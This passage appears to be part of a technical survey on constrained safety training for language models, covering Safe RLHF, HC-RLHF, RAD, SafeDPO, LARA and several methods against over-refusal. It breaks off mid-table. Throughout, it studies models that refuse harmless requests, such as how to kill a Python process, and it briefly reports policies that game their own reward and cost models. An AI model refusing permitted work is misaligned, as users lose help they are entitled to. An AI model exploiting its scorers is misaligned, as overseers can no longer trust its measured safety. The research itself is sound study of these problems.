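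Since $\mu d$ is the same for every answer, each answer's reward is in effect $h - \mu c$, the familiar weighted sum with a weight that moves. The slope of $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to $\mu$ is $d - \mathbb{E}[c]$, which gives the update

$$\mu \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \mu + \alpha\,(\mathbb{E}[c] - d)\bigr),$$

where $\alpha$ sets how fast the multiplier moves.

For the earlier borderline prompt, an answer has helpfulness 1 and cost +1, and a refusal has helpfulness 0 and cost −1. If the policy answers with probability $p$, its average cost is $2p - 1$, so a limit of 0 allows it to answer at most half the time. The matching multiplier is 0.5, which gives the two replies the same score.

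The table starts with a policy that answers 90% of the time and a multiplier of 0, with $\alpha = 0.5$. Each round updates the multiplier first, then multiplies the odds of answering by $e^{2(1-2\mu)}$. This second update is a simple stand-in for a training step and favours whichever reply now scores higher.

| Round | $\mu$ | Probability of answering | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.90 | +0.80 |
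| 1 | 0.40 | 0.93 | +0.86 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.78 | +0.56 |
| 3 | 1.11 | 0.24 | −0.53 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.07 | −0.86 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.10 | −0.81 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 0.42 | −0.15 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.84 | +0.69 |

The multiplier passes the right value in round 2 but keeps rising in round 3, because the average cost is still over the limit. The policy overshoots, refusing 93% of the time by round 4. The multiplier then falls, the policy starts answering again, and by round 7 the cycle is about to repeat.

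Over rounds 1 to 7, the policy answers 48% of the time on average and the multiplier averages 0.52, both close to the correct 0.5. This matches the theory. As Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, explain, the convergence guarantees for this kind of training apply to the average over many rounds. A developer releases a single policy, though, and in this example it could be one that refuses nearly everything or one that answers nearly everything. A KL penalty makes the swings die down, because it pulls the policy back towards its starting behaviour. (With GRPO, the multiplier also needs Girgis and colleagues' fix of normalising each term first.)

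Once the swings settle, the policy is one that training with a fixed weight equal to the final $\mu$ would also favour. In theory, a constraint therefore allows no better trade-off than a fixed weight, but it finds the weight in one training run, whereas Dai and colleagues needed seven to map out the fixed weights. Their learned weight still did better than fixed weights of 1 and 2, perhaps because the best weight wasn't among the seven or because a moving weight helps the policy learn.

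### Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues at Peking University were the first to apply this method to RLHF. Their version relies on the workers' safe-or-unsafe labels because a limit needs a meaningful zero point.

To set a zero point for the cost, the researchers imagined a borderline answer to every prompt, with a cost of 0. They treated each label as a comparison with this borderline answer, so an unsafe label means the labeled answer is more harmful. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the cost model's probability that an answer with cost $c$ is unsafe is $1/(1+e^{-c})$, which is 50% at a cost of 0, 95% at +3 and 5% at −3.

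Both the comparisons and the labels seem necessary. Harmlessness improved much less in an experiment that used a safety classifier's raw scores as the cost, without the comparisons. Without the labels, the cost has no zero point to guide the multiplier, so the method falls back to a fixed weight.

Their update rule, given in an appendix, works on the logarithm of the multiplier, which keeps it above zero:

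$$\ln \mu_{k+1} = \ln \mu_k + \alpha\,\mu_k\,(\mathbb{E}[c] - d).$$

A moving average of recent costs is used to estimate $\mathbb{E}[c]$. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.04, the multiplier starts at 1 and the average cost is 5 points over the limit. The first update adds $0.04 \times 1 \times 5 = 0.2$ to the multiplier's logarithm, so the multiplier becomes 1.22. If the average cost doesn't change, the next two updates raise it to 1.56 and 2.13. If the average cost then drops to 2 points below the limit, the multiplier falls to 1.80.

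The extra $\mu_k$ in the rule makes the multiplier change more slowly when it is small. With the same 5-point violation, a multiplier of 0.1 would rise only to 0.102. After a long period of safe behaviour, training would therefore be slow to react to a new kind of harmful answer.

Dai and colleagues also divide the combined objective by $1 + \mu$, so that a large multiplier doesn't make the updates larger. At $\mu = 1$ helpfulness and cost each get half the weight, and at $\mu = 4$ helpfulness gets a fifth.

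They trained Alpaca-7B in three rounds. In each round, they collected new answers and labels, fitted new reward and cost models, and ran the constrained training. From the second round on, they also attacked the latest model and added the prompts that drew unsafe answers. The last column of the table shows how often each round's cost model agreed with the safe and unsafe labels on test data.

| Round | Limit on average cost | Starting $\mu$ | $\alpha$ | Cost model accuracy |
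|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 95.6% |
| 2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 84.5% |
| 3 | −3 | 1 | 0.04 | 85.9% |

Workers judged 53.08% of the original model's answers harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. On the chess-style rating scale, harmlessness rose by 238 points according to human judges and 268 according to GPT-4, and helpfulness also rose. In the third round, helpfulness scores increased while most answers stayed harmless, which is what should happen once a policy has met its safety limit.

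### Did Safe RLHF reduce over-refusal?

Dai and colleagues didn't measure how often their models refused harmless requests. Their test prompts covered 14 categories of harm, existing safety datasets and their own attacks, but included no set of harmless prompts that merely looked harmful.

One of the researchers' examples suggests that the final model could be too cautious. They asked for the advantages of restricting access to education. The second-round model gave some, such as less crowded classrooms, and the researchers counted this as a successful attack. The final model declined because "it goes against every principle of equitable and quality education." A student preparing for a debate could reasonably have asked the same question.

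*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reran Safe RLHF using that method's published code and tested the resulting model on *XSTest*, with GPT-5.1 as the judge. The model fully or partly refused 8 of the 250 safe prompts (3.2%) and replied safely to 84.5% of the unsafe ones.

That is a low rate of over-refusal, but the constraint may not be the reason for it. The researchers also trained a model with ordinary DPO on the harmlessness comparisons alone. It refused 10 of the 250 safe prompts and replied safely to 81.5% of the unsafe ones. On this test, a helpfulness reward and a learned weight made almost no difference. DPO and PPO are different algorithms, so a fairer comparison would have used a harmlessness-only model trained with PPO.

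Kim and colleagues also asked five people to judge answers to 100 questions from the Safe RLHF data. The judges found 86.8% of the starting model's answers helpful, but only 49.7% of the Safe RLHF model's. Dai and colleagues had reported a rise in helpfulness, but Kim and colleagues' judges were told to ignore morality and personal safety when judging helpfulness. Many of the questions were harmful, including one about how to get away with abusing a pet. Under these instructions, a model that rightly declines such a request counts as unhelpful, so the drop isn't evidence of over-refusal.

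### When an average hides harmful answers

Dai and colleagues' first constraint required every answer to every prompt to have a cost of 0 or less. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they limited the average cost instead.

A policy can meet a limit on average cost and still give many harmful answers. If 90% of answers have a cost of −1 and 10% have a cost of +8, the mean is $0.9 \times (-1) + 0.1 \times 8 = -0.1$. This meets a limit of 0, even though one answer in ten is clearly harmful.

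Needless refusals can even offset harmful answers. Suppose that a good answer to a harmless question has a cost of −1 and a refusal has a cost of −3. Replacing a good answer with a refusal lowers the total cost by 2, and replacing a safe reply at −1 with a harmful one at +8 raises it by 9. Five needless refusals therefore offset one more harmful answer. The policy gains from this exchange if the harmful answer adds more helpfulness reward than the five refusals lose.

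Researchers have tried three ways to tighten the constraint.

#### More certainty about the average

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, start from a different weakness. A training run only estimates the average cost from samples, so a policy that appears to meet the limit may really break it. Their method, HC-RLHF, trains the policy under a deliberately pessimistic constraint:

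$$\text{mean}(c) + K \cdot \text{std}(c) \le d.$$

The factor $K$ is larger when the developer wants more confidence or has fewer samples. After training, the policy takes a safety test on prompts set aside beforehand. From $n$ answers, the test calculates an upper bound on the true average,

$$\text{mean}(c) + t \cdot \frac{\text{std}(c)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $t$ comes from the standard statistical tables for the chosen confidence. If the bound is above the limit, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model, and the developer might go back to the model they started with. With a tolerance of 10%, the chance that the method hands over a policy whose true average breaks the limit is at most 10%.

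The test alone doesn't solve the averaging problem, because more data only makes the developer more certain about the average. The costs in the example above have a standard deviation of 2.7. With 1,000 test answers, the upper bound on the average cost at 90% confidence is about +0.01, just above the limit of 0, so the policy fails. With 4,000 answers, the bound is about −0.05 and the policy passes, although a tenth of its answers are still harmful.

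The pessimistic constraint used in training gives more protection from rare harms, though only indirectly, by penalising spread. With the researchers' settings for $K$, 4,000 test prompts and an invented batch of 64 answers, a policy with this much spread would need an average cost of about −1.9 to satisfy the constraint.

In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and an allowed failure rate of 10%, HC-RLHF never returned a policy that broke the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 trials without a failure would happen only about 4% of the time. But every candidate passed the safety test, so the trials don't show whether the test would reject an unsafe one. The researchers also trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with each method, once at each of five limits. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12.

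When GPT-4 compared the two methods on 100 prompts, HC-RLHF won 46% to 29% on harmlessness and 55% to 30% on helpfulness. The helpfulness result is odd because a stricter constraint leaves fewer policies to choose from, so it can't raise the best helpfulness score a policy could reach. The difference in helpfulness probably reflects how well each run trained. The main experiments didn't test over-refusal.

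The guarantee also assumes that users send the same mixture of prompts that the training data contains. Chittepu and colleagues point out that harmful prompts that were rare in training may become common, or that people may reword them to avoid detection.

#### Limits on the worst answers

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, constrain the whole distribution of costs. Their method, RAD, sorts the costs of the policy's answers from lowest to highest and does the same for the starting model. It then compares the two lists position by position. $Q(q)$ is the cost at position $q$, so $Q(0.9)$ is the cost that 90% of answers don't exceed. The constraint is

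$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\bigl(Q_{\text{start}}(q) - Q_{\pi}(q)\bigr)_+\, dq \;\ge\; \kappa.$$

The small plus sign means that positions where the policy is worse than the starting model count as zero. The weights $w(q)$ set how much each position counts, and $\kappa$ is the total improvement the developer requires. During training, an answer earns a bonus for each marked position whose cost it doesn't exceed, and a Lagrange multiplier sets the size of the bonuses.

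With equal weights, comparing whole distributions is more lenient than comparing averages. Suppose that every answer from the starting model has a cost of 0 and that the new policy has the costs from the earlier example. The costs of its lowest-cost 90% of answers fall by 1 point each, for a total improvement of 0.9. The costs of the worst 10% rise by 8 points, but these increases count as zero. The policy therefore passes with $\kappa = 0.9$, even though its average cost fell by only 0.1. The researchers' guarantee holds in full only if the policy is no worse than the starting model at any position, which they say training typically approaches.

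The protection comes from the weights. One option, conditional value at risk (CVaR), puts weight only on the worst answers, for example the worst tenth. The example policy would fail under CVaR weights for any positive $\kappa$. Other options give every position some weight but increase it, for example exponentially, towards the harmful end.

The experiments fit this reading. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B three times with each version and compared each version with Safe RLHF. The last column of the table shows how often GPT-4o-mini judged each version's answer less harmful than Safe RLHF's, and how often more harmful. The prompts came from HarmBench, a set of harmful prompts not used in training.

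| Version | Safe answers, by the cost model | Helpfulness against Safe RLHF | Less harmful / more harmful on HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | Similar | 38.0% / 39.8% |
| RAD, worst answers only (CVaR) | 97% | Lower | 28.6% / 24.9% |
| RAD, exponential weights | 96% | Similar | 28.0% / 19.9% |

With equal weights, RAD did no better than Safe RLHF. The CVaR version reduced the cost of the worst answers, as intended, but its average cost was higher than Safe RLHF's and it lost some helpfulness. Exponential weights gave the best combination of safety and helpfulness. The HarmBench results had standard deviations of up to eight points between runs, so the smaller leads are weak evidence of a real difference.

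These experiments also do not test for over-refusal, which this method could cause. If the cost model misclassified a harmless question about killing a process as dangerous, it would place a good answer among the worst tenth, where CVaR weights would make it count ten times as much.

#### No unsafe answers at all

Kim and colleagues' SafeDPO returns to the strict constraint that Dai and colleagues had set aside, under which the policy may never give an unsafe answer. In theory this amounts to giving every unsafe answer a reward of minus infinity. With a KL penalty of strength $\lambda$, the best policy then has a simple form:

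$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \begin{cases} \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{h/\lambda} & \text{if } y \text{ is safe,} \\ 0 & \text{if } y \text{ is unsafe.} \end{cases}$$

SafeDPO trains a policy towards this target with DPO, so it needs no reward or cost model. It uses only pairs of answers in which people have marked the more helpful one and labelled each as safe or unsafe. If the more helpful answer is safe, SafeDPO keeps the pair as it is. If only the less helpful answer is safe, it swaps them, so that the safe answer becomes the preferred one. It discards the pair if both answers are unsafe.

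The swaps are essential. When the researchers removed the pairs whose preferred answer was unsafe and made no swaps, about half of the model's answers were safe according to a cost model, compared with 97% for SafeDPO. Human judges rated 94.3% of SafeDPO's answers safe and 93.2% of Safe RLHF's, and found the two about equally helpful. SafeDPO's trained model still gave some unsafe answers, so the zero in the formula describes an ideal policy rather than the trained one.

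On *XSTest*, SafeDPO gave no unsafe replies to the 200 unsafe prompts, while Safe RLHF gave 31. But SafeDPO refused 31 of the 250 safe prompts (12.4%), while Safe RLHF refused 8. Kim and colleagues attribute the higher refusal rate to the strict constraint, which may make a model cautious about harmless prompts that share words with harmful ones.

The constraint doesn't require those refusals. A good answer to "How do I kill a Python process?" is safe, so the ideal policy would still give it. The over-refusal must come from how a real model generalises from a limited set of examples, much as Llama-2's shared refusal direction affected borderline prompts.

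SafeDPO also has a safety margin, which pushes the probabilities of safe and unsafe answers further apart whenever a pair contains one of each. The margin affects training without changing the ideal policy. SafeDPO produced mostly safe answers even with no margin, and a margin of 50 made answers less helpful. The *XSTest* comparison used a margin of 10, so it doesn't show whether a smaller one would have led to fewer needless refusals.

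### Someone still has to choose the limit

A limit is easier to interpret than a weight in one respect, because it doesn't depend on the scale of the helpfulness scores. If a developer doubled every helpfulness score, the multiplier would double and the best policy would stay the same, ignoring the KL penalty. With Dai and colleagues' cost model, a limit of −3 also has a rough meaning, since an answer with that cost has about a 5% chance of being unsafe.

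That meaning depends on the safe and unsafe labels. HC-RLHF and RAD use cost models trained only on comparisons, so their zero point is arbitrary. RAD found that the starting model's average cost happened to be about 0, and then required an improvement of 10 points. We can't tell from that number how safe the resulting policy is.

If the limit is too strict, the model again refuses harmless requests. Suppose the cost model gives a helpful answer to a harmless question a score of −2 and a refusal a score of −4. A policy can then meet an average limit of −3 only by refusing at least half the time, even if every prompt is harmless. If no policy can meet the limit, the multiplier keeps rising. At a multiplier of 99, Dai and colleagues' formula gives helpfulness 1% of the weight, which is close to the safety-only reward that made models refuse almost everything.

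Trying several limits normally requires several training runs. LARA, a method from *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, July 2026), avoids this by leaving the model unchanged and applying the constraint as the model answers. In the simplest version, the model writes several answers to a prompt and a program picks the one with the highest $h - \mu c$.

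LARA finds the multiplier in advance from a small set of prompts. For any fixed $\mu$, the best policy under a KL penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{(h-\mu c)/\lambda}$. The researchers can estimate this policy's average cost by reweighting sample answers from the original model, without any training. They also prove that the average cost never rises as $\mu$ increases:

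$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[c]}{d\mu} = -\frac{\text{Var}(c)}{\lambda} \le 0,$$

where the variance is that of the costs of different answers to the same prompt, averaged over prompts.

A binary search is therefore enough. For Llama-3.2-3B, the right multiplier was 0.6. A search between 0 and 2 would test 1, which meets the limit, then 0.5, which breaks it, then 0.75, which meets it, and so on. The oscillation seen in training can't occur, because the calculation works out the policy afresh for each multiplier and the policy never lags behind.

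With a multiplier of 0, the selected answers were highly harmful. Raising the multiplier from 0.6 to 2 reduced helpfulness for only a small gain in safety, according to separate reward and cost models. At 0.6, LARA's answers were more helpful than SafeDPO's and about as harmless, but a model trained with Safe RLHF had the best trade-off overall.

GPT-4o-mini rated the answers about the same at all three multiplier settings. Chittepu and colleagues think it merges helpfulness and harmlessness into a single judgment of quality, because its two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the two scoring models. They may be right, but its ratings would also stay flat if a higher multiplier changed the scoring models' scores without changing the answers much. Counting refusals at each multiplier, separately for harmless and harmful prompts, would have helped to settle this, but the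 main experiments don't include such a count.

LARA can also select only from what the original model writes, and each reply takes as much computing time as several ordinary ones. If it steers each word instead of choosing among complete answers, the calculated multiplier is a reasonable guess and no longer guarantees that the average cost stays within the limit.

### When the cost model is wrong

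A constraint limits the cost that a model assigns to an answer, which may differ from the actual harm. In the second and third rounds of Safe RLHF, the cost model disagreed with about one in seven human labels. HC-RLHF's guarantee has the same weakness, because its statistical test assumes every score is correct. If the cost model gives a dangerous answer a cost of −2, more test prompts won't reveal the mistake.

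Training makes such errors matter more, because the policy learns to produce whatever the scorers rate well. Kim and colleagues tested their Safe RLHF model with reward and cost models almost identical to the ones used in its training. It had the highest average harmlessness score and got 10 out of 10 for helpfulness, while SafeDPO got 1.3. This large lead disappeared when other scoring models or GPT judged the responses, so part of what the constrained training had achieved was a better fit to its own scorers.

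Moskovitz and colleagues use constraints to limit this kind of exploitation. They call the score beyond which further increases no longer track better quality the proxy point, and they train the policy to reach that score but not exceed it.

Their test was small and didn't involve safety. GPT-2, a 2019 model, had to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One reward measured how closely its line matched the wording of the real one, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. The researchers used separate measures of language quality and variety as a proxy for human judgement. When they trained on either reward alone, quality rose at first and then fell. Because the rewards were correlated, the best pair of scores differed from the two separate turning points. A developer therefore can't safely find the stopping point for each reward on its own.

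The researchers tried several forms of constraint. One keeps the policy as close as possible to the starting model while requiring each score to reach at least its proxy point. Once a score is high enough, its multiplier can fall to zero, but the score may still rise as training raises the other one. Another form requires each score to equal its proxy point. The multiplier can then become negative, so training pushes an excessive score back down. Overall, the constraints improved the separate measures of quality. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later adapted the approach to a single learned reward model, as a baseline for its own method.

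For a safety reward, the proxy point would be the score above which further increases bring only more disclaimers, such as the medical warnings on questions about hot dog toppings, and no less harm. Holding the score there would discourage over-caution directly, whereas Safe RLHF only stops rewarding it. The point is hard to find. Moskovitz and colleagues located it either by fitting a surface to the results of several training runs or by searching during a single run, and both methods need repeated checks against a trusted measure of quality. For a chatbot, that measure would have to detect bland answers and refusals of harmless requests, which the safety reward tends to miss.

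## Can a counterweight teach a model to tell harmful from harmless requests?

A model can over-refuse for two reasons. It may classify a request as probably harmless but still refuse, because training penalized answering too heavily. Or it may be unable to tell the request from a harmful one. Changing the reward weight can fix only the first problem. Whether a counterweight helps with the second depends mostly on which harmless requests it rewards the model for answering.

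### Moving along the curve or improving it

A trade-off curve shows the most helpfulness a given model, data and method can achieve at each level of safety. Changing a reward weight moves the model to another point on the same curve. Improving the curve means getting more helpfulness at the same level of safety.

Suppose a model has only one piece of information about each prompt, a score for how risky it looks, and refuses whenever that score passes a threshold $t$. Harmless borderline prompts score 0 on average and harmful ones score $d$, with normally distributed scores and a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The two kinds are equally common. The model earns 1 for answering a harmless prompt, loses $w$ for answering a harmful one, and gets 0 for refusing. The best threshold is then

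$$t = \frac{d}{2} - \frac{\ln w}{d}.$$

The table gives the resulting error rates in percent.

| Weight on harm $w$ | Over-refusal, $d=1$ | Harmful prompts answered, $d=1$ | Over-refusal, $d=2$ | Harmful prompts answered, $d=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 5.5 | 72.5 | 6.1 | 32.6 |
| 1 | 30.9 | 30.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| 3 | 72.5 | 5.5 | 32.6 | 6.1 |

Within either pair of columns, a heavier weight reduces one error only by increasing the other. A better score ($d=2$ instead of 1) roughly halves both errors at a weight of 1. At a weight of 3, almost all of the improvement is on harmless prompts, where over-refusal falls by 40 points.

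Several ways of making a finished model more cautious mainly move its refusal threshold. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) strengthened refusal by adding a direction to a model's internal activity. Refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rose together, and the gap between them was widest when the direction was added at intermediate strengths, as in the middle row of the table. *RISA* (2026), which corrects refusals after the model has drafted a reply, has an adjustable refusal threshold. Raising it reduced over-refusal slightly but weakened protection against harmful prompts. Operator instructions seem to work in much the same way, as the title of *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) states. "Response bias" corresponds to the threshold here and "discriminability" to $d$.

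Models differ in how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones, as well as in their thresholds for refusing. In the audit by Al Hasan and Biswas, Qwen-2.5-7B refused fewer harmless requests on OR-Bench than Llama-3-8B and also answered fewer harmful ones.

### Refusals attached to harmless words

If a model's internal "looks risky" score depends on the wrong features of a prompt, better training examples might correct it. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* tests this idea. A harmful training prompt contains plenty of harmless wording, and a model that learns to refuse the prompt can also learn to refuse that wording, which the researchers call refusal triggers.

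To extract the triggers, they asked GPT-4o to remove the harm from each harmful training prompt and keep everything else. For example, a request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for steps to open the cabinet and retrieve documents legally. If GPT-4o would not answer the cleaned prompt, they tried again. They then had GPT-4o write three looser versions of each trigger, the last of which could drop any of the original details.

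An uncensored version of Llama-3-8B refused 3.6% of the triggers before safety training. After supervised training on refusals alone, it refused all of the triggers and 96% of their loosest versions. Even giving harmless examples 80% of the weight in the training objective lowered these rates only to 71% and 45%.

The remedy is to use the triggers as harmless examples, each with a helpful answer. The researchers compared 248 of these examples with about 22,000 general instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset. The table shows the uncensored Llama model's results as percentages. Koala contains everyday requests, GSM8K contains school maths problems, and SorryBench contains harmful requests.

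| Training | Harmless examples | Koala refused | GSM8K refused | Hard OR-Bench refused | SorryBench answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.0 | 0.0 | 16.8 | 85.7 |
| Supervised | General | 57.2 | 95.8 | 99.9 | 1.4 |
| Supervised | From triggers | 21.1 | 1.0 | 59.2 | 8.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | General | 6.7 | 0.0 | 98.5 | 8.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | From triggers | 4.4 | 0.0 | 57.1 | 25.3 |

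With general examples, supervised training produced a model that refused nearly every maths problem and refused harmless OR-Bench prompts slightly more often than harmful SorryBench ones. With examples built from triggers, the model distinguished harmful from harmless prompts better, refusing 92% of the harmful ones and 59% of the harmless ones.

Part of the change was still a trade-off, since both trigger-trained models answered more harmful requests, and the share tripled under reinforcement learning. The researchers saw the same trade-off when they built the harmless examples from looser versions of the triggers. Refusals on Koala rose from 21% to between 55% and 60%, while successful harmful requests on SorryBench fell from 8% to about 4%.

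They also write that their method brought refusals below the untrained model's level, but in the supervised Llama experiment the refusal rate was higher on all five harmless tests. They detected refusals by keyword, so a bland answer would have counted as compliance.

### Training without the refusal sentence

The wording of the refusal matters as well as the wording of the request. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split safety-training answers into a stock statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and the reason that follows it. They trained four base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples, varying only the form of the safety answers.

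The table shows how often two of the models complied, in percent. The judge counted partial refusals and overly cautious replies to harmless prompts as failures to comply. In the last row, the reason names the requested action and what is wrong with it.

| Safety answers contain | Llama-3.1-8B, safe XSTest | Llama-3.1-8B, MaliciousInstruct | Mistral-7B, safe XSTest | Mistral-7B, MaliciousInstruct |
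|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement and reason | 39 | 2 | 49 | 0 |
| Statement only | 48 | 2 | 56 | 1 |
| Reason only | 71 | 6 | 75 | 6 |
| Request-specific reason | 80 | 5 | 83 | 8 |

Compliance with the direct harmful requests in MaliciousInstruct rose by a few points. On four sets of jailbreaks, training on reasons alone was about as safe as training on statements and reasons together. The gain on harmless prompts was far larger than the loss on harmful ones, and neither borderline examples nor a new weight caused it.

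One example asks about blowing up a balloon. The model trained on statements and reasons refused, citing potential harm, while the model trained on reasons gave instructions.

Kim and Kim suspected that a fixed opening makes it easy for a model to link refusal to single risky words. They looked for the words that most influenced each model's first output on safe *XSTest* prompts. For the model trained with the statement, a risky word had the most influence in 48 of 79 cases and meaningful content in seven. For the model trained on reasons alone, meaningful content had the most influence in 78.

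Repeating the same sentence seems to cause much of the drop in compliance, whatever the sentence means. Putting "Thank you for asking!" before every reason cut Llama's compliance on *XSTest* from 71% to 44%, nearly as low as with the refusal statement. With fifteen different refusal statements instead of one, compliance was 55%.

In another test, they added the statement only to training answers whose prompts contained a chosen word, then asked the model 50 harmless questions containing that word. Compliance fell from 88% to 72% for "shoot", from 64% to 52% for "steal", and by only three questions out of 50 for "kill". For "money" it fell from 60% to 36%, but compliance on the "money" questions also fell to 42% when the chosen word was any of the others, so most of that drop didn't depend on the word. The experiment supports the explanation but doesn't settle how strong the link is.

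All of this training was supervised. Feng and colleagues found that safety scorers can treat refusal wording itself as a sign of safety, so a later round of reinforcement learning could bring the stock sentence back.

### Separating the prompts before teaching refusals

Another approach, which *Discern Truth from Falsehood* calls contrastive refinement, is to teach the model to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones before teaching it to refuse. The first stage uses 250 harmless prompts from *XSTest* and 500 harmful ones. At a middle layer of the network, training pulls the internal representations of prompts from the same group together and pushes the two groups apart, giving the most weight to the pairs that are hardest to separate. Later layers stay fixed. The second stage is ordinary safety fine-tuning.

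The researchers also tried adding the same harmless prompts to the fine-tuning data instead. The table shows the percentage of prompts refused on the hard subset of OR-Bench and, in brackets, the percentage of replies to harmful prompts that were safe.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Harmless prompts added to it | Contrastive stage first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 (72) | 31 (77) | 17 (81) |
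| Qwen2.5-7B | 66 (95) | 47 (95) | 29 (94) |
| Llama-3-8B | 41 (93) | 41 (91) | 15 (91) |

On prompts that the first stage had not used, refusals fell sharply with little or no loss of safety. The model's low refusal rates on *XSTest* are less informative because its training data included those prompts. Quality declined somewhat. GPT-4o-mini rated the two larger models' answers above those of the ordinary fine-tuned versions only 46% of the time, and Llama's score on OpenBookQA, a science test, fell from 45% to 39%.

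The comparison puts the counterweight at a slight disadvantage, because the added prompts made up about 1% of the fine-tuning data but a third of the data in the contrastive stage. A larger share of answered borderline prompts might have worked better.

A later experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests that a counterweight can teach a model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Their study of gradients had shown how refusals spread from harmful prompts to borderline ones. They also plotted the internal representations of Llama-2-7B-Chat and found that the two kinds of prompt were distinguishable at layer 13 of 32 but increasingly overlapped in later layers. The model seems to have some of the information it needs to tell them apart, then lose it.

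A lower weight on harmful examples would weaken their pull towards refusal, but the researchers rejected it because it could also weaken correct refusals. Their method, GOAL, leaves those examples alone and changes how the model learns from borderline ones. It finds the ten directions that account for most of the harmful examples' gradients, then removes the part of each borderline example's gradient $g$ that lies along them:

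$$\tilde{g} = g - Pg,$$

where $P$ projects a gradient onto those ten directions. Learning to answer a borderline prompt then no longer moves the parameters along the directions that refusals use. A contrastive term, with a weight of 0.1, also pushes harmful and borderline prompts apart.

The training data consisted of 200 harmful prompts, 200 ordinary ones and 100 borderline ones with helpful answers. The table shows the percentage of hard OR-Bench prompts that each model failed to comply with.

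| Model | Before | Plain fine-tuning on the same data | GOAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 37.8 | 41.9 | 29.9 |
| Llama-2-7B | 73.5 | 34.0 | 23.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 80.0 | 41.0 | 27.0 |

For both Llama models, about three-quarters of the improvement came from plain fine-tuning, in which a fifth of the examples were borderline prompts paired with answers. The rest came from GOAL's changes to the gradients and representations. Gemma, by contrast, improved on this test only with those changes. With GOAL, safety scores on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, stayed within a point of those from plain fine-tuning.

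The researchers also retrained the models with contrastive refinement on the same borderline data. This beat plain fine-tuning on hard OR-Bench for all three models but did worse on some other tests. On *XSTest*, for example, Llama-2-13B complied with 84% of prompts after contrastive refinement and 90% after plain fine-tuning. The contrastive stage seems to add less when the data already contain enough borderline prompts with good answers.

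### Rewarding a model that reasons first

Reasoning lets a model work out what a request means before it answers. Kim and colleagues, whose early model refused to explain how to shoot a goal in football, developed a training recipe called TARS that uses this reasoning.

They first had the 1.5-billion-parameter model imitate reasoning about harmful prompts, and stopped early so that its replies stayed varied. Then they used GRPO with the reward

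$$r = f \cdot \begin{cases} s & \text{if the prompt is harmful,} \\ h & \text{if the prompt is harmless.} \end{cases}$$

The format term $f$ is 1 if the reply marks off its reasoning properly and 0 otherwise. The safety reward $s$ is the same one that had caused the collapse when used alone, and $h$ is a general reward model's score, mapped to the range 0 to 1. The harmless prompts included ambiguous ones from the easier part of OR-Bench.

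Kim and colleagues trained the model on five prompt mixes, ranging from 10% to 90% harmful, and measured its safety under four kinds of attack and its compliance on *XSTest*. A larger share of harmful prompts made the model safer, more likely to refuse and briefer in its reasoning. When plotted, the five results form a trade-off curve between safety and compliance, and changing the mix moves the model along that curve.

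They drew the same curve for supervised training, DPO, and reinforcement learning without reasoning, all trained on the same prompts. TARS had the best curve. Changing the mix hardly affected supervised training or DPO. Adding the ambiguous prompts also improved the TARS curve, reducing refusals without reducing safety.

The amount of reasoning varied with the request. The model trained on an even mix averaged 290 tokens (word pieces) of reasoning on requests for hate speech and 457 on requests for advice it might not be qualified to give. Against PAIR, an attack in which another model repeatedly rewrites the prompt, it gave a safe answer 94% of the time when it completed its reasoning, compared with 73% for supervised training.

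Kim and colleagues offer another, weaker piece of evidence. They reduced the models' internal representations of attack prompts and harmless *XSTest* prompts to two dimensions and measured the gap between the groups, which was 2.21 for TARS and 0.88 for reinforcement learning without reasoning. But they made a separate projection for each model, and these projections don't preserve distances well, so the two numbers may not share a scale. The attack prompts also contained strings of text optimised by an algorithm, so the gap could reflect those strings rather than the intent behind the prompts.

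Kim and Kumar followed this work by training a model with one reward for its reasoning and another for the safety of its answer. When they applied the sum of the two to the whole response, the reasoning reward kept growing after answer safety had levelled off. Helpfulness on harmless prompts then fell, even though training rewarded it directly. A counterweight such as this helpfulness reward can therefore fail when another reward has more room to grow.

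They fixed this by applying each reward only to the part of the response it measured. On a combined score for safety and compliance, the model trained this way reached 0.930, compared with 0.910 for the model trained on the summed rewards and 0.892 for the one trained without the reasoning reward. Because the combined score is a quadratic mean, a model can score fairly high by doing well on only one of the two measures, and one that refused everything would still get 0.71.

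### Letting the model look up the rules

In *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, the model can call a tool that retrieves the relevant entries from a list of 107 rules, so it doesn't have to memorise a safety policy. The model decides when to call the tool. The table gives Qwen3-8B's averages at each stage, in percent, over five safety tests and five over-refusal tests.

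| Stage | Safe replies | Over-refusal | Over-refusal on hard OR-Bench |
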